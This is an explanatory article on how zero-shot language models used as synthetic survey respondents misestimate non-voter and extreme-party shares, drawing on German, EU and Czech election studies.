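# Why zero-shot language models misjudge the shares of non-voters and extreme parties in survey data

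## How does a language model stand in for a voter in a survey?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, computes how probable each possible next word is, given some text (strictly, it works with word pieces, or *tokens*). Political scientists also use these models to simulate voters. They describe a real person to the model, ask how that person voted, and record the reply as if it had come from an interview. The simulated person is called a synthetic respondent, and a few hundred or a few thousand of them make up a synthetic sample, or silicon sample.

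The real people behind the descriptions have already said in a survey how they voted, so researchers can check the model's replies against theirs, person by person and in total. The totals are often wrong. In several studies the model predicts almost no non-voters and too many votes for extreme parties, though in others the errors are reversed.

Most of this work uses zero-shot prompting, in which the model receives the description and the question but no example answers from the survey. The model has not been fine-tuned (trained further) on such answers either.

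### From one respondent to a vote share

The main German studies start from the German Longitudinal Election Study (GLES), an academic survey that interviewed people face to face after the federal election of September 2017. *Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, 2024) uses the 1,905 eligible voters in the survey who reported how they voted or that they abstained. For each respondent, it takes the answers that research on German elections links to vote choice: age, gender, education, income, employment, religiosity, residence in East or West Germany, position on a left-right scale, and views on immigration and income inequality. It also includes party identification, meaning which party a person generally leans towards and how strongly, which can differ from the party they vote for.

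The next step turns those answers into sentences, which loses much of the detail. The survey's thirteen income brackets are reduced to three words, and one of them, "medium", covers everything from 1,500 to just under 5,000 euros a month and describes 70% of the sample. An eleven-point scale on immigration is reduced to three phrases, and half the respondents end up under "limit". Some respondents also skipped questions. Von der Heyde and colleagues filled in the missing answers with statistical estimates for 377 people, whereas Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Convenience Samples*, left them missing, reasoning that a refusal to state one's income may itself be informative.

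The finished text is the persona prompt. One example, written in German in the first person, describes a 28-year-old woman in West Germany who has a degree, a job and a medium household income, is not religious, stands left of centre, and identifies rather weakly with the Greens. It ends by asking whether she voted in 2017 and for which party, then breaks off after "Ich habe" ("I have") for the model to finish the sentence. A German sentence of this kind would normally end in *gewählt* ("voted"), but that word was deliberately left out because including it might have made the model less likely to write that the person had not voted.

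The researcher then has to extract an answer from the model. Von der Heyde and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generate up to 30 tokens and searched the text for party names and phrases that meant abstention. They did this five times per respondent at a high randomness setting, collecting 9,525 replies. Holtdirk and colleagues instead used first-token reading, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the first token of each permitted answer. With either method, the researcher repeats the process for every respondent and adds up the results.

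### The American original

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* and called it silicon sampling. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and respondents from the American National Election Studies (ANES), the long-running academic survey of American voters.

They were trying to get around an obvious objection. GPT-3 learned from internet text, and the people who write on the internet are not a fair cross-section of the electorate, so a bare question about how Americans vote will get an answer skewed towards whoever writes most. Their way out was to split the problem in two. Write V for a vote and B for a "backstory", the description of a person. The share of a vote in the population is then

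$$P(V)=\sum_{B} P(V\mid B)\,P(B)$$

The second factor, P(B), is how common each kind of person is. A good survey already supplies this, so the model only has to supply the first factor, which is how people with a given backstory vote. If a silicon sample reuses a survey's own respondents and its totals are still wrong, the error cannot come from the mix of people. Either the model assigns the wrong votes to people of a given description, or the researcher has misread its answers.

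In their main test, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 up to ten facts about each respondent and the start of a first-person sentence about whom the respondent had voted for that year. They then compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the two major candidates' names. The resulting vote shares were close to the survey's. GPT-3 put Mitt Romney's 2012 share at 39.1%, against 40.4% in the survey, and Donald Trump's 2016 share at 43.2%, against 47.7%. For 2020, a year after the model's training text ended, it put Trump's share at 47.2%, against 41.2%. GPT-3 matched individual respondents' votes in 85% to 89% of cases, but among those who leaned towards neither party, agreement fell to 53% in 2020, hardly better than chance. The researchers point out that such people are also the least likely to vote.

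But GPT-3 had no way to abstain in this test. The test counted only words that pointed to one of the two candidates and compared the result with respondents who had named one of the two. Accurate two-party shares therefore don't show whether GPT-3 would get the number of non-voters right.

A further study in the same paper did include turnout. GPT-3 read a mock interview containing eleven of a respondent's answers and predicted the twelfth. The main finding concerns how strongly the answers are associated with each other, not the share each answer gets. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the model as fairly well calibrated on some questions when it has the answers to all the others. The procedure leaves the researcher many choices, and *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate* (2025) reran the mock interviews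 on 500 of the ANES respondents under a range of configurations.

Synthetic respondents are attractive because they cost far less than real interviews, which people increasingly turn down. One of the three studies in *Out of One, Many*, on the words people use for partisans, cost $29 in GPT-3 fees. In the post-election wave of the German survey GLES, the response rate fell from 45.4% in 2009 to 27.5% in 2017, when 44.1% of the eligible sample refused or broke off (Bieber and Etzel 2020, *Bericht zur Datenqualität der GLES*). Researchers hope to use synthetic respondents to test draft questions before fieldwork, fill in answers that real respondents left out, and cover groups that interviewers struggle to reach. Some hope to replace part of the survey.

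### Germany in 2017

Germany makes a harder test than the United States because a voter there has more than two serious options. Each voter casts two votes, a first for a local candidate and a second for a party list. The second largely decides how many seats a party gets, and it is the one the German studies ask about. Six groupings matter:

- **Die Linke** (the Left party), the furthest left of the six.
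- **The Greens**, left of centre and environmentalist.
- **SPD**, the centre-left Social Democrats.
- **FDP**, the Free Democrats, economically liberal and right of centre.
- **CDU/CSU**, the centre-right Christian Democrats. The CSU stands only in Bavaria and the CDU everywhere else, so surveys treat them as one.
- **AfD** (Alternative for Germany), on the far right. It had no seats in the previous parliament and won 94 in 2017.

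"Extreme parties" here means Die Linke and the AfD. The term describes their places at the two ends of the list of answers, not how similar they are.

Holtdirk and colleagues added two more answers, "small party" and "non-voter", for a total of eight. They dropped the few respondents who had spoiled their ballot or did not know how they had voted. Von der Heyde and colleagues kept spoiled ballots as a ninth answer, but only 11 people gave it.

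### Measuring the error

Three measures do most of the work, and Holtdirk and colleagues define all of them. The aggregated vote share of answer *i* is the average, over all N respondents, of the probability that the model gives to that answer:

$$\hat{P}(i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{p}_j(i)$$

The true share P(i) has the same form, with a 1 for each respondent who gave answer *i* and a 0 for everyone else. Some studies count one answer per respondent instead of averaging probabilities, which can greatly change the results for rare answers. If a model gives each of 100 people a 15% chance of having stayed at home, averaging yields 15 non-voters, while counting each person's modal (most probable) answer yields none.

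Total variation distance (TVD) condenses the errors in all the shares into one number:

$$\mathrm{TVD}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\hat{P}(i)-P(i)\right|$$

where k is the number of possible answers. The half is there because anyone missing from one category turns up as a surplus in another, and the sum would otherwise count that person twice. Here is an invented example with 100 respondents and four answers:

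| Answer | Survey | Prediction | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Far left | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Far right | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Non-voter | 18 | 2 | 16 |

The differences add up to 36 percentage points, and the TVD is half of that, or 0.18. This means that at least 18 of the 100 synthetic respondents would have to change their answer for the shares to match.

Macro-F1 looks at individuals. For each answer it combines precision (of the people to whom the model gave this answer, how many really gave it?) and recall (of the people who really gave it, how many did the model find?), and then averages over the answers:

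$$F1_i=\frac{2\times\text{precision}_i\times\text{recall}_i}{\text{precision}_i+\text{recall}_i}\qquad F1_{\text{macro}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}F1_i$$

Every answer counts equally in that average, so a model that misses nearly all the non-voters pays for it even if non-voters are few.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose the model in the invented example made the fewest mistakes consistent with its predicted totals, assigning 16 non-voters and 2 centre voters to the extreme parties and everybody else correctly. It would get 82 out of 100 answers right. Its F1 scores would be 0.98 for the centre, 0.67 for the far left, 0.75 for the far right and 0.20 for non-voters. Its macro-F1 would be a respectable 0.65, even though it misclassified eight in nine non-voters.

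Predicted shares can be exactly right even when many individual predictions are wrong, because the mistakes can cancel out. Suppose that, instead of using a model, we write the true answers on 100 cards, shuffle them, and deal one to each respondent. The shares are exactly right and the TVD is 0, but only about 42 people get their own answer back, and the macro-F1 drops to around 0.25.

Something similar happens with real data. Holtdirk and colleagues trained CatBoost, a conventional classifier that uses no language model, only on respondents from the state of Thuringia, then reweighted those respondents to look more like the whole country. Macro-F1 rose from 0.286 to 0.327. The TVD, if anything, got worse, rising from 0.138 to 0.160, though the confidence intervals overlap.

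### The survey is not the electorate

All these measures treat the survey as correct, but it overstates turnout by about 13 percentage points. Turnout among the 1,905 GLES respondents was 89%. Official turnout in 2017 was 76.2%, according to the Federal Returning Officer's *2017 Bundestag Election* (2017).

Party shares in election results are percentages of valid votes, while those in the GLES include people who stayed at home. The raw counts in the Federal Returning Officer's *Arbeitstabellen für die Bundestagswahl 2017* allow a comparison on both bases. All figures in the table are percentages, and the GLES columns come from the unweighted counts that von der Heyde and colleagues report.

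| Answer | Official, valid votes | GLES, valid votes | Official, all eligible | GLES, all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 32.9 | 29.8 | 24.8 | 26.5 |
| SPD | 20.5 | 20.0 | 15.5 | 17.7 |
| Greens | 8.9 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 11.8 |
| FDP | 10.7 | 11.8 | 8.1 | 10.5 |
| Die Linke | 9.2 | 11.1 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| AfD | 12.6 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Small party | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Invalid vote | – | – | 0.7 | 0.6 |
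| Non-voter | – | – | 23.8 | 10.8 |

More than half the non-voters are missing from the survey. The Greens do much better in it than they did in the election, and the AfD does worse. Some of these differences may arise because 32% of the respondents lived in East Germany, which has about a fifth of the population. Die Linke is stronger there, which could explain some of its surplus. But the AfD is also stronger there, which makes its shortfall more striking.

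Surveys outside Germany also record too few non-voters. Selb and Munzert compared 130 surveys from 43 countries with official results in *Voter overrepresentation, vote misreporting, and turnout bias in postelection surveys*. All but two overstated turnout, by 13 percentage points on average, the same as the German gap.

Surveys overstate turnout because people who abstain from elections also tend to abstain from surveys, and because some non-voters who do take part say they voted. To separate the two effects, Selb and Munzert gathered 49 studies that had checked respondents' claims against official voting records. On average, turnout was 1.4 times as high among people who took part in the survey as among those who did not. About 27% of the non-voters who took part claimed to have voted. Voters reported having abstained in fewer than 1% of cases.

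Non-voters are less likely to respond to surveys, and some who do respond falsely claim to have voted, so the two effects compound. Selb and Munzert illustrate the first with a hypothetical election in which turnout is 70% and half the sample responds. If 80% of the respondents voted, then 60% of the non-respondents must have voted. So 30 in every 100 citizens abstained, but only 20 in every 100 respondents did. At the average rate of false claims, about 15 of those 20 would admit to abstaining, which is half the true figure. The 49 studies come from Ireland, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, not Germany, so we cannot tell from them how much each effect contributes to the GLES gap.

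This affects who the recorded non-voters are as well as how many. Abstainers who agree to a long interview about politics are more politically involved than those who refuse, so they resemble voters more closely than the average abstainer. Some people recorded as party voters presumably did not vote, and a model that correctly predicted this would be scored as wrong. *Bias in self-reported voting and how it distorts turnout models*, a study of Danish voters, warns that both kinds of error can hide real relationships between people's characteristics and whether they vote.

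Matching the survey and matching the electorate are therefore different goals. The TVD between the GLES shares in the last column and the official shares of all eligible voters is 0.14. A model that reproduced the German electorate perfectly would thus score 0.14 against GLES, close to the invented example with its missing non-voters. Von der Heyde and colleagues explicitly ask whether a model can produce estimates like those from interviews, not whether it can predict an election. That is the fair test for a silicon sample built from GLES respondents, since the personas describe people who agreed to be interviewed. It also makes "too many" and "too few" relative to the survey. A prediction of 2% non-voters is too low by either standard, but 17% is too high for the respondents and too low for the country.

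## What did models predict for the 2017 German election?

Two studies gave language models descriptions of nearly the same GLES respondents and got contradictory totals. GPT-4o, tested by Holtdirk and colleagues, predicted hardly any non-voters and far too many AfD votes. GPT-3.5, tested earlier by von der Heyde and colleagues, predicted too many non-voters and too few AfD votes. Both models predicted too many votes for Die Linke.

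### Eight models, mostly without non-voters

Holtdirk and colleagues tested eight models zero-shot: OpenAI's GPT-4o in its November 2024 version, three Llama 3 models from Meta and four Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba. The suffix on a Llama or Qwen name gives the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, so 8B means eight billion. Most of the paper concerns models that the researchers trained on part of the survey, sometimes an unrepresentative part such as students only. The zero-shot models were not trained on any of it, so the choice of training sample doesn't affect their predictions.

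Each model received a task instruction, followed by the respondent's survey answers in the original German wording. An earlier version of the paper lists the predicted vote shares as numbers, while the revised version shows them in a chart and describes the same pattern. All shares below are percentages, and the last column shows the TVD calculated from each row.

| | Non-voter | Die Linke | AfD | CDU/CSU | SPD | Greens | FDP | Small party | TVD |
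|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Survey** | 14.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 25.5 | 17.1 | 11.4 | 10.1 | 3.7 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 18.1 | 18.7 | 8.9 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 37.0 | 9.9 | 31.6 | 4.4 | 10.2 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5 | 7.7 | 5.5 | 48.8 | 26.7 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 69.9 | 22.6 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
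| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.8 | 15.8 | 2.4 | 44.5 | 12.9 | 18.8 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.5 | 36.4 | 2.2 | 18.5 | 9.3 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.0 | 8.6 | 3.6 | 33.7 | 37.8 | 12.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.3 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 59.6 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 21.2 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

Predicting too few non-voters was one of the models' most consistent errors. Seven of the eight models put non-voters below 3%, compared with 14.5% in the survey. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, which predicted 25.5%, even though the next smaller and next larger Qwen models predicted 1.0% and 2.8%.

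Errors for the extreme parties were much less consistent across models. GPT-4o gave Die Linke and the AfD about 24% each, or nearly half of its synthetic electorate combined, compared with 18% in the survey. Llama-3.1-8B put Die Linke at 37%, almost four times its true share, but overestimated the AfD by less than two points. The other six models all underestimated the AfD. Of the eight models, four overestimated Die Linke and four underestimated it. The claim that models give too many votes to both extremes therefore fits GPT-4o well, Llama-3.1-8B barely, and none of the others. Errors in the middle of the spectrum get less attention but were just as common. Seven models underestimated the FDP, and all eight underestimated small parties.

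These estimates of the totals are poor. Giving each of the eight answers an equal 12.5% would produce a TVD of 0.20, lower than every model's in the table. Models with the same TVD can also fail in different ways. GPT-4o and Llama-3.2-3B both score 0.33, but GPT-4o moved votes to the two ends of the political spectrum, while Llama-3.2-3B gave three quarters of all respondents to CDU/CSU and SPD.

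Repeating the official result, including abstentions, would have scored about 0.11. Holtdirk and colleagues use a similar comparison to address the concern that the models had memorised a widely reported election. A model that relied on memorised results should have come close to the true shares, and none of these did. The researchers treat this as indirect evidence only, since a model might still benefit in less obvious ways from coverage of the election in its training data.

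### With and without party identification

The researchers ran every model twice, once with party identification in the prompt and once without. People who withhold their vote in a survey tend to withhold their party identification too, so the second version is closer to the real task of filling in missing votes. Prediction is also much harder without party identification. In a conventional logistic regression, randomly shuffling it among the respondents cut accuracy by about 31 percentage points, roughly four times the loss from shuffling age, the next most useful item.

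Leaving out party identification made every method less accurate, especially the zero-shot models. Their main error with party identification in the prompt was predicting too few non-voters, and without it they also over-predicted Die Linke and the AfD. This difference is less clear for GPT-4o, because the paper also mentions its large errors on both parties when discussing prompts that included party identification.

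The table above has one row for each zero-shot model and does not separate prompts that include party identification from those that don't. GPT-4o's row is very unlikely to come only from prompts that include it, because 28% of the respondents identify with CDU/CSU and GPT-4o predicted only 18.1% for the party. Its 24.5% for the AfD is therefore probably higher than it would predict from a full description.

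Larger models were not reliably better either. When the prompt included party identification, Llama-3.1-8B had a lower macro-F1 on individual respondents than the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

In workshop slides from an earlier stage of the project, *Fine-tuning LLMs for Data Augmentation and Synthesis*, Holtdirk and Haensch (2024) concluded instead that language models tend to under-predict right-leaning parties. They compared Llama-3-8B with the published GPT-3.5 results. In the later table, most models still under-predicted the FDP and AfD, with GPT-4o the exception for the AfD. Six of the eight models, however, over-predicted CDU/CSU.

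### What GPT-3.5 got wrong

Von der Heyde and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 over-predicted the Greens, Die Linke and non-voters, and under-predicted the FDP, the AfD and small parties. It predicted 16.5% non-voters, compared with 10.8% in the survey. Its predictions for CDU/CSU and SPD did not differ from the survey by a statistically significant amount.

Averaged over the five completions per person, 46% of GPT-3.5's predictions matched the respondent's own report. As a benchmark, the researchers fitted a multinomial regression, a standard statistical model that estimates the probability of each answer, using the same items as the personas. It scored 0.62 overall, compared with 0.46 for GPT-3.5. The comparison favors the regression because it learned from these respondents' votes, whereas GPT-3.5 had seen none of them. But it shows that the personas contained more information about the vote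 than GPT-3.5 extracted.

The table below gives the F1 score for each answer. The second column shows the percentage of each party's voters who also identify with that party, calculated from the researchers' cross-tabulation of votes and party identification.

| Answer | Voters who identify with the party | GPT-3.5's total | F1, GPT-3.5 | F1, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 76% | about right | 0.62 | 0.73 |
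| SPD | 71% | about right | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Greens | 65% | too high | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Die Linke | 59% | too high | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| AfD | 41% | too low | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| FDP | 38% | too low | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Small party | 20% | too low | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Non-voter | – | too high | 0.25 | 0.35 |

GPT-3.5 was almost always worse at finding a party's voters when a smaller share of them identified with the party (second column). The regression has the same weakness but does better for the AfD, where its lead over GPT-3.5 is the largest in the table, at 0.25. Von der Heyde and colleagues also single out the FDP, where the regression leads by 0.16. This lead is large relative to GPT-3.5's low score, but in absolute terms it is slightly smaller than for the Greens or Die Linke.

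Both models had trouble identifying non-voters. GPT-3.5 marked 16.5% of respondents as non-voters, while 10.8% reported abstaining. Given these shares, its F1 score of 0.25 implies that only about one in five of the people it marked as non-voters had reported abstaining, and that it found about a third of those who had.

Some of the predicted abstentions were clear errors. In 84 of the 9,525 completions, GPT-3.5 treated the person as ineligible to vote. It considered 51 too young, although 16 of these were between 30 and 94 years old. It considered another 16 too old, although German law sets no upper age limit, and gave no reason for the remaining 17. These errors are too few to explain the surplus of predicted abstentions, which persisted when the researchers removed the affected personas.

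### The cues behind the predictions

Von der Heyde and colleagues fitted the regression again, using GPT-3.5's predictions instead of the real votes, and compared the effects of each item to see which parts of a persona influenced the predictions.

Party identification had much the same effect in GPT-3.5's predictions as in the survey. In both, naming the SPD, the Greens, the FDP, Die Linke or the AfD as one's party raised the chance of a vote for it. Left-right position also had similar effects on votes for Die Linke and the AfD, the parties at the two ends of the scale. Most of the other effects did not match. In the predictions, living in East Germany made a vote for Die Linke or the AfD more likely, and being a woman made a vote for the Greens or Die Linke more likely. Neither had such an effect in the survey once the regression took the other answers into account. Education and income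 helped distinguish AfD voters from voters for the Greens, the FDP and Die Linke in the survey, but not in the predictions.

GPT-3.5 also missed how some answers make a vote for other parties more or less likely. In the survey, people who identify with the Greens are much less likely to vote AfD, and vice versa, but GPT-3.5's predictions did not reflect this. They did reflect that people who want to limit immigration rarely vote Green, but not that these people are more likely to vote AfD. The regression on the real votes found this link to the AfD using the same three categories, so the coarse wording does not seem to explain why GPT-3.5 missed it, even though half the personas contained the word "limit".

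The researchers attribute the low predicted shares for the FDP and AfD to GPT-3.5's reliance on party identification. They write that only half of these parties' voters identify with the party they chose, but their cross-tabulation implies about four in ten, because some people who identify with these parties vote for another party or don't vote. More than a quarter of FDP voters identify with CDU/CSU, and a model that predicts a CDU/CSU vote for everyone who identifies with CDU/CSU will misclassify all of them.

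Reliance on party identification explains the shortfalls better than the surpluses. Fewer respondents identify with the Greens or Die Linke than vote for them, so a model that simply followed party identification would under-predict both parties, but GPT-3.5 over-predicted them. The extra predicted votes must have come from respondents who identify with another party or with none.

GPT-3.5 cannot have followed party identification very consistently either. The researchers' cross-tabulation shows that predicting a vote for the party each person identifies with would be right for about 55% of all respondents, even if every prediction for people without a party were wrong. GPT-3.5 was right for 46%, although its prompt included party identification and a dozen other facts. Part of the gap may come from the high randomness setting, which sometimes produces an answer other than the model's most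 probable one.

If the rule also predicts that everyone who identifies with no party will not vote, it is right for 59% of respondents, close to the regression. It then predicts too many non-voters (22%) and too few votes for the FDP (5%) and the AfD (under 5%), which are three of the errors GPT-3.5 made. GPT-3.5 may therefore have overestimated non-voters because it took the lack of a party as a sign that someone would not vote.

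### Why the studies disagree

In both studies, models predicted too many votes for Die Linke and too few for the FDP and small parties, at least if GPT-4o represents the later study. The studies disagree on whether models predict too many or too few non-voters and AfD votes. They also differ in almost every design choice.

| | GPT-3.5 study | GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen study |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Completes a text | Answers in a chat |
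| Persona | First-person sentences, answers merged into broad categories | Survey answers in their original wording |
| Question | Whether the person voted and, if so, for which party | Which party the person voted for |
| Party identification | Always included | Included in one version, left out in the other |
| Missing survey answers | Filled in with estimates | Left as missing |
| Reading the answer | Keywords in the full reply | Probabilities of the first token |
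| Adding up | Five random replies per person | Average probabilities |
| Non-voters in the survey data | 10.8% | 14.5% |

The last row shows surprisingly different non-voter shares, 10.8% in the earlier dataset and 14.5% in the later one, although both studies use the 2017 post-election survey. The party shares are consistent with both datasets having the same number of voters for each party, so the later one seems to contain about 80 more non-voters, though it is unclear why. GPT-3.5's prediction of 16.5% is nearly six points too high compared with the earlier dataset, but only two points too high compared with the later one. GPT-4o's 1.9% is far too low compared with either.

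Missing answers are one of the other differences that cannot explain much. When von der Heyde and colleagues reran the 377 incomplete personas without filling in the missing answers, the predicted share of non-voters fell from 16.5% to 14.6%, and the other shares moved by tenths of a point. The fall is puzzling. These people make up a fifth of the sample, so predicted abstention among them would have had to drop by almost ten points, yet they report in the same appendix that GPT-3.5 was *more* likely to predict abstention for personas with missing answers. But a shift of two points in either direction would do little to close the gap of nearly fifteen points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

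The method of adding up should matter even less. Drawing several random replies from a model and counting them approximates its average probabilities. The approximation is not exact here, because the GPT-3.5 study used a temperature of 0.9. Temperature controls randomness: at 1 the model's probabilities stay as they are, and below 1 the likelier answers gain. If a model gives someone a 15% chance of having abstained and an 85% chance of having voted, a temperature of 0.9 reduces the 15% to about 13%:

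$$\frac{0.15^{1/0.9}}{0.15^{1/0.9}+0.85^{1/0.9}}\approx 0.127$$

That is a small change, and in the wrong direction. It would give GPT-3.5 fewer non-voters, not more.

The choice of model, by contrast, could explain the whole disagreement. The later study tested eight models under the same design, and their predicted shares still ranged from 0% to 25.5% for non-voters and from 0.1% to 24.5% for the AfD. These ranges are wider than the gap between the two studies. One of the eight, Qwen2.5-3B, over-predicted non-voters and Die Linke and under-predicted the AfD, the FDP and small parties, as GPT-3.5 did. The two models' errors differ in direction only for the Greens.

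The difference in predicted abstentions could still come from the prompt. The GPT-3.5 prompt first asked whether the person had voted, and was worded so as not to discourage a "no". The question in the later study asks which party the person voted for, which assumes they voted even though "non-voter" counts as an answer. GPT-3.5 did predict more abstentions, as one would expect from its prompt, but nobody has tested the two wordings on the same model. Holtdirk and colleagues used a single prompt for their zero-shot tests and acknowledge that another might have changed the results.

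Party identification could partly explain why the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o results differ on the AfD. Only about 4% of the respondents identify with the party, so including this information in the prompt could keep a model's AfD share low. GPT-3.5's prompts always included it. GPT-4o's tabulated shares probably include prompts that lacked it, and the zero-shot models overestimated most on those prompts. Still, GPT-4o seems to have made large errors on the AfD even with the full description, so giving both models the same information would probably narrow the difference without eliminating it.

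How researchers read the answers could affect the number of non-voters they find. GPT-3.5 sometimes began with *gewählt* ("voted") and then wrote that the person had not voted. Von der Heyde and colleagues could count such a person as a non-voter because they searched the full reply and asked again when it contained no vote choice. A method that reads only the first token would miss the later words. Holtdirk and colleagues warn that first-token probabilities are unreliable in zero-shot use, and suggest that a tendency to avoid certain answers may explain the missing non-voters.

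A clean test would give both models both prompts and interpret the answers both ways. The GPT-3.5 half probably can't be run anymore, because OpenAI was due to retire text-davinci-003, the version used in the study, by January 2024.

### Is GPT-3.5 closer to the real turnout?

Officially, 23.8% of eligible voters did not vote, so GPT-3.5's prediction of 16.5% is closer to the true share of non-voters than the figure from the survey it was supposed to imitate. Von der Heyde and colleagues raise the general possibility that a model's predictions might reflect the population better than a survey does, because they do not inherit that survey's errors, but leave this for others to study.

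For this to be more than luck, GPT-3.5's extra non-voters would have to be people who abstained but told the interviewer they had voted. Such people exist, but probably not enough of them. If 27% of the non-voters in the sample falsely claimed to have voted, the average Selb and Munzert found in other countries, then the true share of non-voters among the respondents was nearly 15%, which is close to GPT-3.5's total. But that means only about 4 in every 100 respondents were hidden abstainers, while GPT-3.5 labeled about 13 in every 100 as non-voters even though they had reported voting. Even if those 13 included all 4 hidden abstainers, the other 9 would be errors.

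Compared with the official result, the survey has too many Green and Die Linke voters and too few AfD voters, and GPT-3.5 exaggerated all three errors. The party shares therefore also give no sign that the model's predictions reflect the actual electorate better than the survey does.

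## Does the pattern appear in other elections and with newer models?

Models also predicted too few non-voters in most of the other elections where non-voting was a possible answer, but they mostly did not overpredict votes for extreme parties. In South Korea, they predicted almost no votes for candidates outside the top two.

Most of these studies score the model against official results, whereas the two German studies used the respondents' own reports. Surveys contain too few non-voters, so a model that predicted every persona correctly would still seem to predict too few non-voters when scored against official results.

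### The European Parliament election of 2024

In *United in Diversity?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2024) studied all 27 member states of the European Union. They prompted GPT-4-Turbo, their main model, before the June 2024 European election, so the result could not have been in its training data. They based the personas on 26,047 eligible voters who had answered the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, a year earlier.

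Each persona gave a person's age, gender, education, occupation, social class and type of residence. It also included four attitudes (interest in politics, left-right position, views on European integration and trust in the EU) but not party identification. The prompt listed the main parties in the person's country, asked whether the person would vote and for which party, and told the model to answer with just "No" or a party name if possible.

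GPT-4-Turbo predicted an average turnout of 83%, but the actual average was 49%, according to slides that von der Heyde (2025) presented at a webinar. It therefore predicted 17% non-voters instead of 51%. The make-up of the survey explains only part of this gap. If turnout among survey participants was 1.4 times that of non-participants, which is Selb and Munzert's average ratio, then turnout among the Eurobarometer respondents was at most 1.4 times 49%, or 69%.

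Real turnout varied more between countries than predicted turnout did, so the predictions were closest where many people voted. Compulsory voting made no difference to the predictions. The 17% is also close to the share of non-voters that GPT-3.5 predicted for the 2017 German election (16.5%), though real abstention was more than twice as high in the European election. The match may be a coincidence, since two different models produced the figures, but it would also make sense if models predicted roughly the same turnout for any election.

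GPT-4-Turbo also missed party shares by 7 to 15 percentage points on average, and it identified the winning party in 11 of the 27 countries. In a country with ten parties, even an average error of 7 points would mean a TVD of 0.35, about as bad as GPT-4o's 0.33 for Germany in 2017. The errors were smaller for green and left parties than for the others.

LMU Munich's *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024) reports that, for Germany, GPT-4-Turbo overestimated turnout and underestimated support for right-wing extremists. On the 2017 data, GPT-4o also overestimated turnout, but it overestimated support for the far right. This difference counts against a simple explanation of GPT-4o's AfD surplus, that models inflate the extremes when they aren't given a person's party identification. GPT-4-Turbo wasn't given it either, yet it underestimated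 the far right.

Predictions were better for Western countries with widely spoken languages than for Eastern European countries with Slavic languages. To see whether the language of the prompt explained the gap, the researchers repeated the test in German, French, Polish, Swedish and Slovak. Native-language prompts generally made the turnout predictions worse. They made no difference in Poland, because the English prompt had already done badly there. For party shares, English worked better than the native language in Germany and Sweden and slightly worse in France and Poland. Translating the prompt therefore does little to improve predictions for the countries where they are worst.

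The researchers also ran a version without the four attitudes, and its predictions of both turnout and party shares were worse in every prompt language. Including attitudes therefore helps, but even a model given each person's level of political interest predicted far too few non-voters.

Two other models did no better overall. Llama 3.1 overestimated turnout by even more, though its errors on party shares were smaller. Mistral 7B could not do the task. Its replies tended to state that the answer was difficult to know, and they were so long that they were cut off.

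### The Czech election of 2021

*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result from the Czech Republic. The researchers built personas from 3,880 respondents to a national survey and gave them to four OpenAI models. Each persona was written in Czech and contained ten facts, including age, education, district, household income and interest in politics. The researchers deliberately left out opinions on political issues, and the personas did not mention a preferred party.

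Their main innovation was to have the model estimate the probability that each person voted, and the probability that they chose each party if they did, instead of picking one party or "non-voter". The best models' party shares differed from the official result by about 2.5 percentage points on average, similar to the error of the final pre-election polls. If that average covers all nine answers, the TVD is about 0.11, a third of GPT-4o's figure for Germany.

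That score says almost nothing about non-voters, and the formula shows why. Call person *i*'s predicted chance of voting $t_i$, and their chance of choosing party *p* if they vote $q_{i,p}$. The predicted share of party *p* is then

$$\hat{V}_p=\frac{\sum_i q_{i,p}\,t_i}{\sum_r\sum_i q_{i,r}\,t_i}$$

where *r* runs over all the parties. The denominator is the predicted number of voters, so the shares always add up to 100% however many people stay at home. If a model halves everybody's chance of voting, the top and the bottom of the fraction both halve, and the party shares stay exactly as they were.

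Here is an invented electorate of 100 people. Fifty of them support party A whenever they vote, and the other fifty support party B.

| | Votes for A | Votes for B | Turnout | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real result | 40 | 20 | 60% | 67% |
| Model 1 | 50 | 25 | 75% | 67% |
| Model 2 | 10 | 5 | 15% | 67% |
| Model 3 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 50% |

Models 1 and 2 get the party shares exactly right with very different turnouts. Only model 3 gets them wrong, because it doesn't account for A's supporters being twice as likely to vote as B's. Accurate party shares are therefore evidence, at most, that a model partly captures which party's supporters vote more, and only if those supporters' turnout rates clearly differ.

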